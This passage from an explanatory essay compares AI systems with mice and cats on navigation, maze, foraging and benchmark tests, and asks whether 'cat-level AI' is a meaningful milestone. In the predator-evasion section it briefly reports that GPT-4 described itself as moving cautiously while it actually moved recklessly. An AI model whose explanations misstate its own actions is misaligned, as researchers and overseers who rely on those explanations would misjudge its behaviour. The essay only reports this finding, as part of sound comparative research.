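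For a machine, the most important part of the test's context is probably the interface, which determines what it sees, what actions it can take and how often it can act. Practice also matters, and a machine may get a million attempts where a mouse gets a few thousand, but the mouse starts with abilities that evolved before the test.

### Animal-AI

Animal-AI was the first large attempt to give machines animal tests. *The Animal-AI Environment* describes it as a virtual laboratory. The machine steers a ball around a square arena, which it sees from the ball's position. Green and yellow spheres give it a reward, as food would for an animal, and red ones take reward away.

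Researchers released Animal-AI in 2019 along with a contest, the Animal-AI Olympics. More than 60 entrants built agents without seeing the test tasks, so they couldn't train their agents on them. The organisers later published all 900 tasks, grouped into ten levels. At level 1 the agent only has to reach the food, at level 8 it has to remember food that has gone out of sight, and at level 10 it has to use objects as tools.

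Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment*, compared AI agents with people, including data from 59 children aged six to ten who did 40 of the tasks. Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024), in *A Little Less Conversation, A Little More Action, Please*, gave the same 40 tasks to three language models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models completed some tasks in the first two levels but very few of the harder ones, and the children did better at every level. The models never beat the ten best contest entries, though those agents had trained in the arena.

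The interface put the models at a disadvantage. They steered by writing commands such as "turn 180 degrees" and received one picture after each set of commands, so a model that turned around could miss food it would have seen partway through the turn. They often narrowly missed a sphere and had to turn back. They could write at most 30 sets of commands per task, and unlike the children, they couldn't learn from one task to the next. Mecattaf and colleagues accept that steering may have been harder than the reasoning they wanted to test.

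These models are now far out of date, but nobody seems to have published scores for newer ones on the same 40 tasks. Other tests suggest that vision remained a weakness for some time. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* describes a set of visual puzzles given to both models and 80 children. Most of the models scored below the average three-year-old, and the best, a preview of Gemini 3 Pro, trailed six-year-olds by about 20 percentage points. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) has harder puzzles, such as counting tangled loops, that require looking repeatedly at different parts of a picture. GPT-5.5 solved 9 of 85, while three people averaged 96 per cent.

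*Training Object Permanence in World Models* (2026) comes closer to an animal test than either of those, because it covers objects that pass out of sight or run into solid barriers, much as experiments on infants and animals do. But it ranks fourteen video-generating models against each other, so even the best of them might fail a test that a lemur passes.

### Mice and people in the same maze

Mice, people and machines have all tried the same maze, in which every corridor splits into two and only one dead end has water. *Humans and Mice Navigate Mazes Alike. Can AI Beat Them?* (Guimarães, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares earlier results from mice in the dark with results from people in a virtual copy who could see only a step or two ahead. In an hour the mice collected an average of 18.6 rewards and the people 16.4, a small difference compared with the variation between individuals.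 Some people were slower because they followed the wall, a rule they already knew for solving mazes.

So "mouse-level" and "human-level" mean almost the same thing in this maze, although the everyday ladder puts mice and humans at opposite ends.

Guimarães and colleagues tested the language model o1-mini and a simple trial-and-error learner called a DQN in a virtual maze. Neither found any reward when it knew only what was immediately around it. The experimenters then gave both agents their coordinates and the direction they were facing. o1-mini found the reward a few times in 600 steps, still fewer than a typical mouse or person in a similar time. The DQN learned the best route, but needed 100,000 steps. These took the computer a minute, but would take a person about 18 hours at the speed people moved in the maze.

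Mice have to work out their position from their movements, and seem to be good at it. On their first trip they took 8.1 minutes on average to find the water but 4.5 minutes to get home. The DQN received its coordinates, so it didn't have to solve this part of the problem.

### Mice and an agent facing a predator

*Of Mice and Machines* (Han, Espinosa and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed comparison of how mice and a machine behave. Eight thirsty mice had to cross an arena full of obstacles to reach water while a robot chased them. The robot headed for the mouse when it could see it, and otherwise searched a random spot out of its view. If the robot got close enough, it hit the mouse with a blast of air.

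The researchers copied the arena in a simulation and trained an agent by reinforcement learning. The agent planned its moves with a world model, as LeCun recommends. It gained 1 point for reaching the goal without being caught and lost 1 for being hit by an air blast.

The agent behaved very differently from the mice, though its success rate alone might suggest mouse-level ability. It succeeded on about 80 per cent of runs and the mice on 86 per cent. The mice visited 77 per cent of the arena and the agent only 21 per cent. About 70 per cent of the mice's routes kept close to the walls, while the agent never did this and went almost straight for the goal. The mice also avoided the robot after a single air blast, whereas the agent needed several.

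The agent that Han and colleagues describe as lacking an instinct for self-preservation may simply have been doing what they rewarded. Agents of this kind usually value sooner rewards more, so suppose each step of delay makes any reward or penalty count for 5 per cent less. Hurrying would then be the better choice. A direct run of 7 steps that succeeds 80 per cent of the time is worth 0.95^7 × (0.8 − 0.2), or about 0.42 points. A cautious run of 14 steps that succeeds 86 per cent of the time is worth 0.95^14 × (0.86 − 0.14), or about 0.35.

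The researchers then changed what the agent cared about. They multiplied the penalties in its memory by 200 and made it avoid situations where its estimates for different actions varied widely, as they did when the predator appeared. This made it behave much more like a mouse:

| | Mice | Original agent | Modified agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length of a run, in steps | 14.0 | 7.1 | 13.9 |
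| Runs that began with a wait | 27.7% | 0% | 32.4% |
| Overlap with the places mice visited | – | 20.9% | 86.1% |

Some differences remained. The mice kept to the walls even after they knew the task well, while the modified agent cut through the middle when it was safe.

Most of the original gap in behaviour therefore seems to come from motivation, not intelligence. The mice's ability to learn from one air blast is harder to explain away, though Han and colleagues point out that evolution had prepared them to avoid predators.

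GPT-4 also controlled the simulated mouse for a smaller number of runs. It wrote that it was "moving cautiously towards the goal" but then moved as recklessly as the original agent, so a researcher who read only its explanations would have misjudged its behaviour.

### The Mouse vs. AI competition

The 2025 Mouse vs. AI competition tested whether agents could cope as well as mice when a scene suddenly looks different. Thirsty mice ran on a floating ball with their heads held still, while screens around them showed a virtual landscape with trees, shrubs and moving shadows (Schneider, Canzano and colleagues, *Mouse vs. AI*, 2025). On each trial a grey target appeared somewhere ahead, and a mouse that reached it within five seconds got a drop of water.

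Entrants trained agents in the same landscape, using small greyscale images. The agents could practise in normal conditions and in fog. The organisers then tested them in both and in three secret conditions. The score was halfway between an agent's average success rate and its success rate in the worst condition. An agent that always succeeded in four conditions and always failed in the fifth would average 80 per cent but score 40 per cent.

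In *Navigating Simply, Aligning Deeply*, Pham, Dao and colleagues (2026) describe how they built the winning agent from a small network with only two layers for processing images. It scored 95.4 per cent, with an average of 96.8 and a worst result of 94. A 24-layer network they also tried scored 66 per cent because its success rate fell to 51 per cent in the worst condition. They think it had memorised details of the training scenes. Rescaling the images to cancel out changes in overall brightness raised the small network's score from 91.8 to 95.4.

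Mice took about 13 training sessions to become experts, meaning they reached the target on at least 70 per cent of trials at full distance. Schneider and colleagues report that the mice maintained high success rates in difficult conditions where the organisers' simple agents often failed. The winning agent succeeded on at least 94 per cent of trials in every condition, so it probably matched or beat the mice at this task.

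This result doesn't show that the agent sees better than a mouse. Sessions with the mice usually ended when they had drunk enough and began to slow down, so some of their failures may have come from a loss of interest. The mice also had to steer by turning a ball with their feet. The reward never lost its effect on the agent, which had trained for about 1.75 million steps.

A second contest measured how well activity inside an agent's network predicted the activity of neurons in the mice's visual cortex. The winning network reached an average correlation of only 0.152, and the much smaller network that won the foraging contest reached 0.145. Neurons are noisy, so nobody should expect a correlation near 1. Still, a network can evidently do a mouse's task very well without working much like a mouse's brain.

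### Nine rodent experiments in text

*CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026) was the first study in which a language model outscored rodents on a whole battery of tests. It redrew nine classic rodent experiments as grids of text characters, with symbols for the walls and the animal. The experiments include several mazes, a box with levers, and a shuttle box, where a signal warns the animal to move to the other side to avoid a shock.

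The model can move forward, turn left, turn right or stay put. Nobody tells it what the goal is, so it has to find out from the rewards, as a rat would. These are the average success rates for a selection of players:

| Player | Success |
|---|---|
| Simple reinforcement learner | 31.2% |
| Random moves | 38.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 55.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the best open-weight model tested | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.6% |
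| Rodents (estimated) | 78.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.1% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.7% |

Random moves already succeed more than a third of the time, so the range that reflects any skill is narrower than it looks.

Opus 4.7 leads the rodents by less than 8 percentage points, and the scoring method alone could produce a lead of that size. Each model tried every task in three views (a map from above, a cropped map around the animal, and a rough first-person picture), and only the best of the three scores counted. The leading models had just ten trials per view, so luck can raise the best score considerably. A model with a true success rate of 80 per cent in every view would score about 90 per cent on average.

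Bugaud estimates that using only the map from above would lower the scores by about 5 to 15 points. That would put Opus 4.7 between 72 and 82 per cent, which could be above or below the rodents' scores.

### Where the rodent scores came from

The rodent scores are estimates, because no rodent took these tests. Bugaud based them on published learning curves for similar experiments, most of which didn't measure success as a simple yes or no. In the water maze, for example, researchers had measured how far a mouse swam before it found the platform. Bugaud estimated from the curve that 85 per cent of trained mice would have reached it within the text version's time limit. The other eight estimates range from 70 to 90 per cent, and the average of all nine is the 78.9 per cent in the table.

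Bugaud calls these values "order-of-magnitude reference points", so the decimal place means very little. The shuttle-box figure comes from rats that had been exercising on a treadmill and avoided the shock about 70 per cent of the time, compared with about 53 per cent for rats that hadn't exercised.

The rodent figures also come from animals that had several sessions of training, and as many as 30 for one memory task. The models had no such practice, which put them at a disadvantage, but their training data probably included a lot of text about rats in mazes.

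### What the text versions leave out

In a real water maze, a mouse has to swim through cloudy water until it finds a platform it can't see, and then remember where the platform was. In the text version, the platform appears as a symbol on the map, so a simple route-finding program can reach it every time without any memory for places. A model still has to work out that the symbol is worth reaching, but the mouse faces a different problem. The star maze has the same flaw.

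The text version also leaves out the animal's body. Real mice swim or run continuously, leave scent trails and feel the walls with their whiskers, while the model moves from square to square. Food becomes a positive number and an electric shock a negative one, so hunger and fear can't help or hinder the model. The overhead map also gives the model a view of the whole maze at once, which a mouse inside it doesn't have.

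Animal tests adapted for machines best preserve the need to learn from rewards and to keep track of what has already happened. In the radial arm maze, the player has to collect food from four of eight arms without going back to an arm it has emptied. The best open-weight model did this in 10 per cent of trials and Opus 4.7 in all of them, compared with an estimated 70 per cent for rodents. Even if the total scores are unreliable, Opus 4.7's result is a large improvement on a task that depends heavily on memory.

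The shuttle box showed the opposite pattern. Most of the leading models avoided the shock on only 10 to 40 per cent of trials, and none reached the rats' 70 per cent. The simple reinforcement learner avoided it every time, although it failed all the spatial mazes and had the lowest average in the table. Bugaud suspects that the leading models lost time because they acted too cautiously early on.

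### One model, many scores

Bugaud also varied the interface for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one setting at a time. Its average ranged from 20 to 57 per cent:

| Setting | Success |
|---|---|
| Chooses 16 moves at a time | 20.0% |
| Sees its last 10 exchanges | 26.7% |
| Chooses 1 move at a time | 28.9% |
| Told to reason step by step | 31.9% |
| Chooses 4 moves at a time | 51.9% |
| Sees only its last exchange | 57.0% |

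Some of this makes sense. A model that commits to 16 moves can't react if the third takes it into a wall. A long record of old positions may distract a small model, which can do better with its own short notes.

Some of the variation is noise, though. Bugaud ran the standard settings several times as a baseline, with 15 trials per task, and the results ranged from 31.1 to 46.7 per cent. Still, the interface seems to matter at least as much for this model as the choice of tube did for the cats, whose cylinder scores ranged from 74 to 99 per cent. Bugaud concludes that a score reflects the model and its interface together.

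### Models in control of robots

*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a study published by Anthropic, tested how well general-purpose language models could control a robot arm, a four-legged robot and a humanoid, mostly in simulation. Performance depended as much on the method of control as on the model.

Controlling a legged robot's joints directly is extremely hard for language models. Keeping the robot upright takes about 83 decisions a second, and the models can make at most one every two or three seconds. Most failed even when the simulation was paused while they generated each decision. The models did better when they wrote a program to control the robot. Several kept a four-legged robot balanced this way for nearly two seconds, which the researchers considered long enough to show that it was stable. None of the models' programs got a humanoid robot to stand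 up from the ground.

Walking is less of an obstacle than this suggests, because ready-made walking controllers exist for most commercial four-legged robots. A model using one only has to choose the speed and direction. With such a controller, the best model, Claude Mythos Preview, averaged 54 out of 100 across eleven navigation tasks, including mazes and a search for a hidden ball.

Some of these tasks resemble animal experiments. In one, the robot has to get round invisible walls to reach a goal it can see, a bit like an animal trying to reach food in a transparent cylinder. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 15 per cent and Opus 4.7 scored 3 per cent. Cats do far better with the cylinder, but a cat can go straight to an open end, while the robot has to find the walls first. In another task, the robot follows markers to a goal and has to return after they disappear. The models still struggled when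 they had to remember a layout or keep track of their own position, which mice in the dark maze did on their first trip.

The models also used a robot arm to attempt simulated kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove. When they chose each movement themselves, they completed 0 to 5.5 per cent of them. They did much better when they supervised a controller that other researchers had already trained to turn camera images into arm movements. The controller usually did even better alone, although the best models could help it with tasks it couldn't do by itself. There are no animal scores to compare with these.

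These results mostly show how well a chat model performs without training in robotics. A robot with purpose-built software may do much better at its intended job, as Meta's V-JEPA 2 did when it moved objects in unfamiliar laboratories.

Household tasks are hard for models even in simulation. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026) tested ten leading models on 157 simulated tasks. Only eight tasks were solved by all ten models, and seven of those came from a household simulator that uses symbols instead of pictures. Another 39 were solved by only one or two models, and about half of those were household chores.

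Unfamiliar problems are even harder. Princeton's *AI Agents that Generate Knowledge Must Learn via Interaction* (2026) reports that agents based on some of the best models available in March 2026 failed the hard tasks in BuilderBench, which require exploration and creativity. The researchers suspect that the agents don't explore enough, both physically and in their reasoning. If so, they resemble the agent that saw only a fifth of the predator's arena.

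### One mouse and several machines

On this evidence, machines have reached mouse level at finding a target in a changing virtual landscape and come close at getting past a simulated predator. They have arguably also reached it on text versions of rodent experiments, where Opus 4.7's perfect record in the radial arm maze is stronger evidence than its lead in the overall average. In the dark maze, a machine found the best route only after it was given its position.

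A different machine achieved each of these results. The foraging network has learned only to run towards a grey target, and the predator agent has learned only one arena. Opus 4.7 is the most versatile of them, but it scored 3 per cent when it had to steer a robot round invisible walls. Any healthy mouse can learn all the mouse tasks, and can also feed itself, climb and build a nest.

None of these tests was made for cats, so they can't settle LeCun's claim that AI is not yet as smart as a house cat. To test the claim, researchers would have to decide which of a cat's abilities should count, then give cats and machines the same tasks.

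## Do the abilities of AI systems fit on one scale?

Language models that do well on one benchmark (a standard set of test questions) usually do well on most others, so a single number can rank them fairly well. But the same models fail some tests that almost any person passes, and a ranking that works for models may have no sensible place for a person or a cat.

### 179 models on one scale

Models soon get nearly everything right on an old benchmark, so researchers write a harder one. As a result, a model from 2023 and a model from 2025 may have no tests in common. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by placing models and benchmarks on the same scale. Each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*. The predicted score is:

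score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

A model scores 50 per cent when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, GPT-4 should score about 23 per cent and GPT-5 about 88 per cent.

Ho and colleagues found the values that best fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Those scores cover only about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark, but they overlap enough to compare the models. If one model has been tested on both an easy benchmark and a hard one, its two scores let us compare models tested on only the easy one with models tested on only the hard one.

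The zero point and the size of a unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius. GPT-5 is 1.05 units above GPT-4, but it makes no sense to call it 1.66 times as capable.

The single number predicts benchmark scores well, with an average R² of 0.81 (1 would be perfect) for benchmarks with more than 40 scores. It also predicts the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person, better than most individual benchmarks do.

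Some of the exceptions follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on a coding benchmark, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On a benchmark that includes images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Greg Burnham analysed much the same data and found a second dimension, which he called "Claudiness". It combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

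Ho and colleagues say that one number can't fully describe a model, and that they used one for simplicity. Their scale also has the same weighting problem as animal test batteries, because splitting a benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its weight. The benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning, so the scale does too.

### A general factor among models

Other researchers have looked for a general factor in models' scores, using the same kinds of calculation as the animal studies. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac did this for 591 models in 2024. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, did it for 156, and Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, for a much smaller set:

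| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Variance explained by the first factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

The studies used different methods and different numbers of tests, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable. Still, all are above the 40 to 60 per cent that Krakauer gives as typical for human intelligence tests.

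One factor may not fully describe the abilities of AI systems. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found that the first factor explained almost 70 per cent of the variance, but that up to three factors were larger than chance would produce. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier study that found three correlated factors, for comprehension, reasoning and language modelling. The comprehension factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of model size, so these factors may partly reflect the fact that bigger models do better.

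Release dates have a similar effect. Suppose you measured the shoe size, vocabulary and running speed of children aged five to fifteen. All three would rise with age, so one factor would explain most of the variation. Among ten-year-olds alone, the same measurements would hardly correlate.

Krakauer tested whether steady improvement over time accounts for the general factor by removing the part of each score that it could explain. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90 to 77 per cent, so time explains some of the general factor but not most of it. Other likely causes are that companies train their models on much of the same internet text and try to improve on the same benchmarks.

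Krakauer also suggests that the general factor is weakening as models specialise. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92 per cent of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80 per cent among those from the next six months, and 64 per cent among later ones. The last figure comes from only four models, so at most three components can explain any variance, and even random scores would give the first component at least a third and usually much more. Models released close together, like the class of ten-year-olds, also probably differ less in overall ability, and some of the tests had become too easy to separate them. When Krakauer added new models to the whole group instead of analysing each period separately, the first component still explained more than 90 per cent of the variance.

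Krakauer then removed the general factor. Models that did better than expected on competition mathematics tended to do better than expected on graduate-level science too. The same was true of school arithmetic and coding. Most of the other pairs had negative correlations. Krakauer interprets these as specialisation hidden beneath the general factor, but the calculation itself produces negative correlations. The five tests had almost equal weights in the factor, so the remainders of each model's five scores had to add up to roughly zero. If the remainders varied equally, their average correlation would be −0.25, and Krakauer's figure was −0.24. The two positive correlations are more interesting, though they are based on only 19 models.

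Ilić and Gignac prefer to say that their factor measures achievement rather than intelligence, because they found little evidence that it reflects an ability to solve new kinds of problems.

### Research mathematics and tangled ropes

Some of the models near the top of these rankings do extremely badly at tasks that people find easy. People averaged 96.1 per cent on ActiveVision, a picture test from the July 2026 paper *An Exam for Active Observers*, while the best model, GPT-5.5, solved 10.6 per cent. The test has 17 kinds of puzzle, with five pictures of each. In one, you follow a rope through its crossings and list the labels it passes, and in another, you count the patches of cloth that match a template.

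People took about half a minute per picture. GPT-5.5 got nothing right on 11 of the 17 kinds of puzzle, and Claude Fable 5 solved only 3.5 per cent of the pictures.

By the same month, a Fable model had helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when polynomial formulas can be reversed. According to the mathematician Terence Tao, the counterexample is extremely quick to check but would be very hard to find by brute force. In May, an internal OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had failed for decades to settle either question, while almost anyone who can see well can follow a rope.

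The models' trouble with the pictures doesn't seem to come from too little thinking. Raising GPT-5.5 from no extended reasoning to its highest setting increased the cost per picture nearly a hundredfold, but its score only from 2.4 to 10.6 per cent. It also scored 2.4 per cent when it received the questions without the pictures. On puzzles that required an ordered list of what a path passes, models usually went wrong within the first step or two, and none got a whole path right. When counting, they missed a larger share of the objects in more crowded pictures.

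Letting the models write and run their own image-analysis programs helped a lot. Fable 5 then solved 50.6 per cent, though each picture took about 14 minutes and cost $7.63. The programs often misidentified shadows and textures as parts of the puzzle, and the models did not catch these errors, even when they were obvious from the result.

The researchers designed the puzzles so that no short description in words would be enough to solve them. ActiveVision therefore shows that a very large gap exists, but not how common such gaps are in everyday tasks. Companies have released newer models since July, so the gap may now be smaller.

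### Profiles instead of totals

Researchers call this kind of unevenness "jaggedness". One response is to stop adding scores together and give each system a capability profile. Google DeepMind proposed a way to do this in March 2026. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, divide cognition into ten faculties:

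- perception
- generation (producing speech, text or movements)
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition (knowing about and controlling one's own thinking)
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses
- problem solving
- social cognition

The last two faculties combine several of the others. Researchers would give unpublished tests of each faculty to an AI system, then to a representative sample of adults who had finished secondary school. The system's score on a faculty would be the percentage of those adults it outscored.

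A system that beats 99 per cent of people on nine faculties but only 10 per cent on the tenth has a high average, about 90. That average does not show the weak faculty, yet Burnell and colleagues expect any system with a serious weakness in even one faculty to fail at some real tasks that most people can do.

So far this is a plan. The profiles in the paper are of hypothetical systems, and Burnell and colleagues say that metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition lack good tests.

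*Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) profiles six AI systems and compares its approach to the high jump. If you know that an athlete can clear two metres, you can predict how they will do at three. You can predict much less from knowing that they cleared 85 per cent of past jumps, because you don't know how high the bar was.

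The study used two language models to rate almost 20,000 existing test questions from 0 to 5 on how much they required each of 18 abilities, such as working memory. It dropped two abilities because the two models' ratings for them didn't agree, and merged the rest into eight groups because questions that required one ability often required others too. A statistical model was then used to estimate each system's level in each group from the questions the system passed and failed.

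The systems' performance varied more between abilities than between model families. Object permanence (keeping track of things that are out of sight) and action planning were among their weakest abilities. Animal psychologists test similar abilities when they hide food behind screens, and Yann LeCun says cats have similar abilities that language models lack.

It is hard to call any ability the "weakest", though, because Prunty and colleagues don't assume that a level-4 question about memory is as hard as a level-4 question about other people's thoughts. A low level on one ability may partly reflect how they wrote its rating instructions.

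Unevenness also appears between tasks that seem almost the same. In *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026) asked 30 versions of older models for as many different ideas as they could produce, first on general questions and then on scientific ones. The two scores had a correlation of 0.76. If the scores follow a bell curve, the two rankings would disagree on the order of about 23 per cent of pairs of models. Individual models were also uneven within science. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best in neuroscience and worse in fundamental physics.

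Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, suggest that models are weakest at abilities that leave few traces in their training data. People write down their conclusions much more often than they record how they noticed a mistake or changed their minds. Companies' benchmarks also rarely test such abilities, so the weaknesses are easy to miss. This explanation is plausible for metacognition but fits ActiveVision less well, because the classification Mineault and colleagues use lists visual perception among the things AI already does well, and there are plenty of pictures to train on. *An Exam for Active Observers* suggests that models may struggle because they convert a picture into a fixed set of data once and can't look again as a person does. Mathur and colleagues mention differences in size, design and later training, which could explain why models differ from each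 other but not why they share a weakness.

### How both findings can be true

A general factor describes how the members of a group differ from each other. If every model has the same weakness, the weakness doesn't make the models differ, so the factor can't reveal it. These invented scores show what happens:

| | Law exam | Coding | Following a rope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 50 | 40 | 2 |
| Model 2 | 70 | 60 | 4 |
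| Model 3 | 90 | 80 | 6 |
| A person | 60 | 10 | 96 |

Among the three models, every pair of tests has a correlation of 1, and a single factor explains all the variance. You could predict any model's score for following a rope from its law exam score. But the same rule would predict a score of 3 for the person, who got 96. Adding that person changes the correlation between coding and following a rope from 1 to −0.82.

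Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three psychological tests and gave them to ten models and small groups of people. The models' average scores on these tests correlated at 0.86 with their scores on ordinary benchmarks, so the new tests largely reflect the same general factor. But people and models had difficulty with different parts of the tests.

In one test, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and should avoid boxes that can't contain one. People averaged 0.98 out of 1 when they could see a record of their moves and 0.90 when they had to remember which boxes they had opened. The models always had the record, but several still scored close to zero on the hardest picture version. GPT-5's score on one version rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when it also received the same information as text. On a test of finding patterns, people found pictures easier than letters and symbols, while the models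 generally did better with text.

Haznitrama and colleagues also checked whether the conditions that were hard for people were hard for each model. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro matched people about as well as people matched each other. For the other eight models, the relationship was close to zero or negative. The main comparison included only 11 people, so the exact figures are uncertain, but most of the models clearly differed from people in more than their overall level of ability.

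A cat is even further from the group, since it can't take a law exam and none of the data behind these factors includes cats. So a model's position on Ho's scale can show that it is ahead of GPT-4, but not that it is ahead of a cat.

### Capability and generality

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues distinguish a system's capability from its generality, and can describe both without comparing the system to a group. They plot how often the system succeeds at each level of difficulty. Its capability is the area under this curve, and its generality depends on how close the curve comes to a single sharp drop.

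They calculate generality from a quantity called spread:

spread = √(2*M* − capability²)

To get *M*, you multiply each difficulty by the success rate at that difficulty and add up the results. Generality is 1 divided by the spread, so a smaller spread means a more general system.

Here are three invented systems that face tasks with difficulties from 0 to 10:

| System | Capability | Spread |
|---|---|---|
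| Passes everything up to 5 and nothing above | 5 | 0 |
| Passes half the tasks at every difficulty | 5 | 5 |
| Fails everything up to 5 and passes everything above | 5 | 7.1 |

All three have the same capability, but only the first is perfectly general. A machine that can refute a famous conjecture but can't follow a rope has something in common with the third, even though the third seems absurd.

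Individuals can also be general by this measure when their group has no general factor. When 496 people solved a set of mazes, no single factor explained more than 12.3 per cent of the variance, but some people reliably solved the easier mazes and failed only the harder ones. In a test of continuing letter patterns, two simple programs had high capability but were less general than most people. They continued some difficult sequences built on regular steps but failed easy ones built on other rules.

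One comparison tested how well people, macaques and six neural networks, all now old, recognised distorted pictures of objects. People's ability was the most general. People and macaques always got more than 60 per cent of the easiest pictures right, but none of the networks did.

Machines can be more general than people. In another set of tasks, simple learning programs were about as capable as people but more general.

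The answer depends on how researchers measure difficulty. If they count how many people fail a task, following a rope is easy, and a model that can't do it looks much less general. The same model may look quite general if they count how many models fail, because following a rope is then one of the hardest tasks. A similar problem arose in a test where ten rats had to pick out a new smell from ones they had already met. Their success hardly depended on how many smells they had to remember, so the formula gives them low generality, but the number of smells may just be a poor measure of what is hard for a rat.

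### Scales based on people

Some of the same researchers are now trying to measure a task's difficulty by how many people in the world could do it. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) starts from scales on which almost everyone succeeds at level 0. The original rule of thumb was that each step up should cut the number of people who succeed by a factor of ten. Level 3 would then mean the same thing for a memory task as for a reasoning task, which is not true of Prunty's levels.

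They checked the rule against people's results on school tests, reasoning tests and a large British health study. It held for hardly any ability:

| Ability | Factor by which each step reduces the number who succeed |
|---|---|
| Handling a large volume of material | 32 |
| Attention | 17 |
| Metacognition | 6.7 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 |
| Comprehension | About 1 |

Of the people who reach a given level on the first scale, about one in a thousand reach the level two steps higher, compared with about one in 26 on the knowledge scale. On the comprehension scale, the supposedly harder questions were barely harder. After correcting for these differences, Romero and colleagues found that current AI ranks higher relative to people in knowledge than in other abilities. This is some evidence that AI's uneven abilities aren't just a product of badly matched scales.

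But the corrections rest on estimates, because nobody has tested a representative sample of the world's population. Romero and colleagues had language models use the results of the people who took each test to estimate how everyone would do. They checked the method by having the models predict a whole sample's results from one part of it, such as the younger participants. On one set of reasoning tests, the predictions were off by only 3 to 4 percentage points on average. On international school tests, they were off by 12 to 16 points, and their correlation with the true results was only about 0.5 to 0.7. The smaller group's unadjusted results had a correlation of about 0.83, so the language models seem to have made the estimates worse on those tests.

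Even a perfect version of this scale would be poorly suited to rating a cat or a mouse. Nearly all people can walk across a cluttered room, remember where the food is and notice when something has moved behind a chair, so these tasks would all be at or near level 0, where the scale hardly separates them. Yet they include much of what a cat does better than a robot.

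## Is animal-level AI a coherent milestone on the way to human level?

"Cat-level" can be a coherent milestone if someone specifies what the machine has to do and under what conditions. Whether it lies on the way to human level depends on the forecaster's definition of "human-level", since only some definitions require a cat's physical abilities.

### The argument for long timelines

People who think human-level AI is far away often argue roughly like this:

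1. Today's AI systems lack important abilities that a cat has.
2. Human-level AI needs those abilities.
3. They will take a long time to build.
4. So human-level AI is a long way off.

The argument that machines can't be near human level while they lack abilities that a cat has doesn't depend on a single ladder of intelligence, though it sounds as if it does. It works just as well if "abilities that a cat has" is replaced with a list, such as predicting what will happen when you push something, planning a route through an unfamiliar room, and learning a new movement in a few tries. The argument then doesn't assume that cats rank above machines, or that a machine must go through a catlike stage. The cat only shows that a brain can have these abilities without language.

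In this form, the argument sets an earliest possible date for human-level AI. If human-level AI needs several abilities, it arrives when the last of them does. Suppose machines match lawyers in 2030, mathematicians in 2032 and cats in 2045. If human-level AI needs all of these abilities, it arrives in 2045, at the same time as cat-level AI. If it doesn't need the cat's abilities, it arrives in 2032. The cat's abilities therefore affect the forecast only if they are necessary and arrive last.

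The first premise is probably true for now, at least for robots. Zador and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that no machine could build a nest, forage for berries or care for young. The gap is much smaller in simulation, as the tests with mice showed. Most of the disagreement is about the other two premises.

### Whether human-level AI needs a cat's abilities

The second premise is true by definition if "human-level" means able to do everything people can do. Under that definition, a machine that can't clear a table isn't human-level, however good it is at mathematics. But the conclusion then applies only to machines that can do everything people can, so it can't be used to predict, for example, when AI could replace most programmers.

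The premise would be more interesting if machines needed physical understanding to reason well about other things. Bing Brunton, who is helping to build a detailed model of a fruit fly's brain and body, suggests something like this in *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026). The only systems we agree are intelligent are humans and some animals, and they all have bodies, so building embodied systems may be necessary for reaching intelligence. This argument is weak on its own, because humans and animals are also all made of living cells.

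Evidence since 2022 counts against the strong version. That year, Zador and colleagues wrote that language models struggled with causal reasoning and physical common sense because they had no experience of the real world. Later models, which also had no bodies, helped settle mathematical questions that had been open for decades. A narrower claim is that a machine needs physical understanding to run a laboratory or design an engine. That may well be right, but this need would delay only some of the things people want from human-level AI.

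### How long the missing abilities would take

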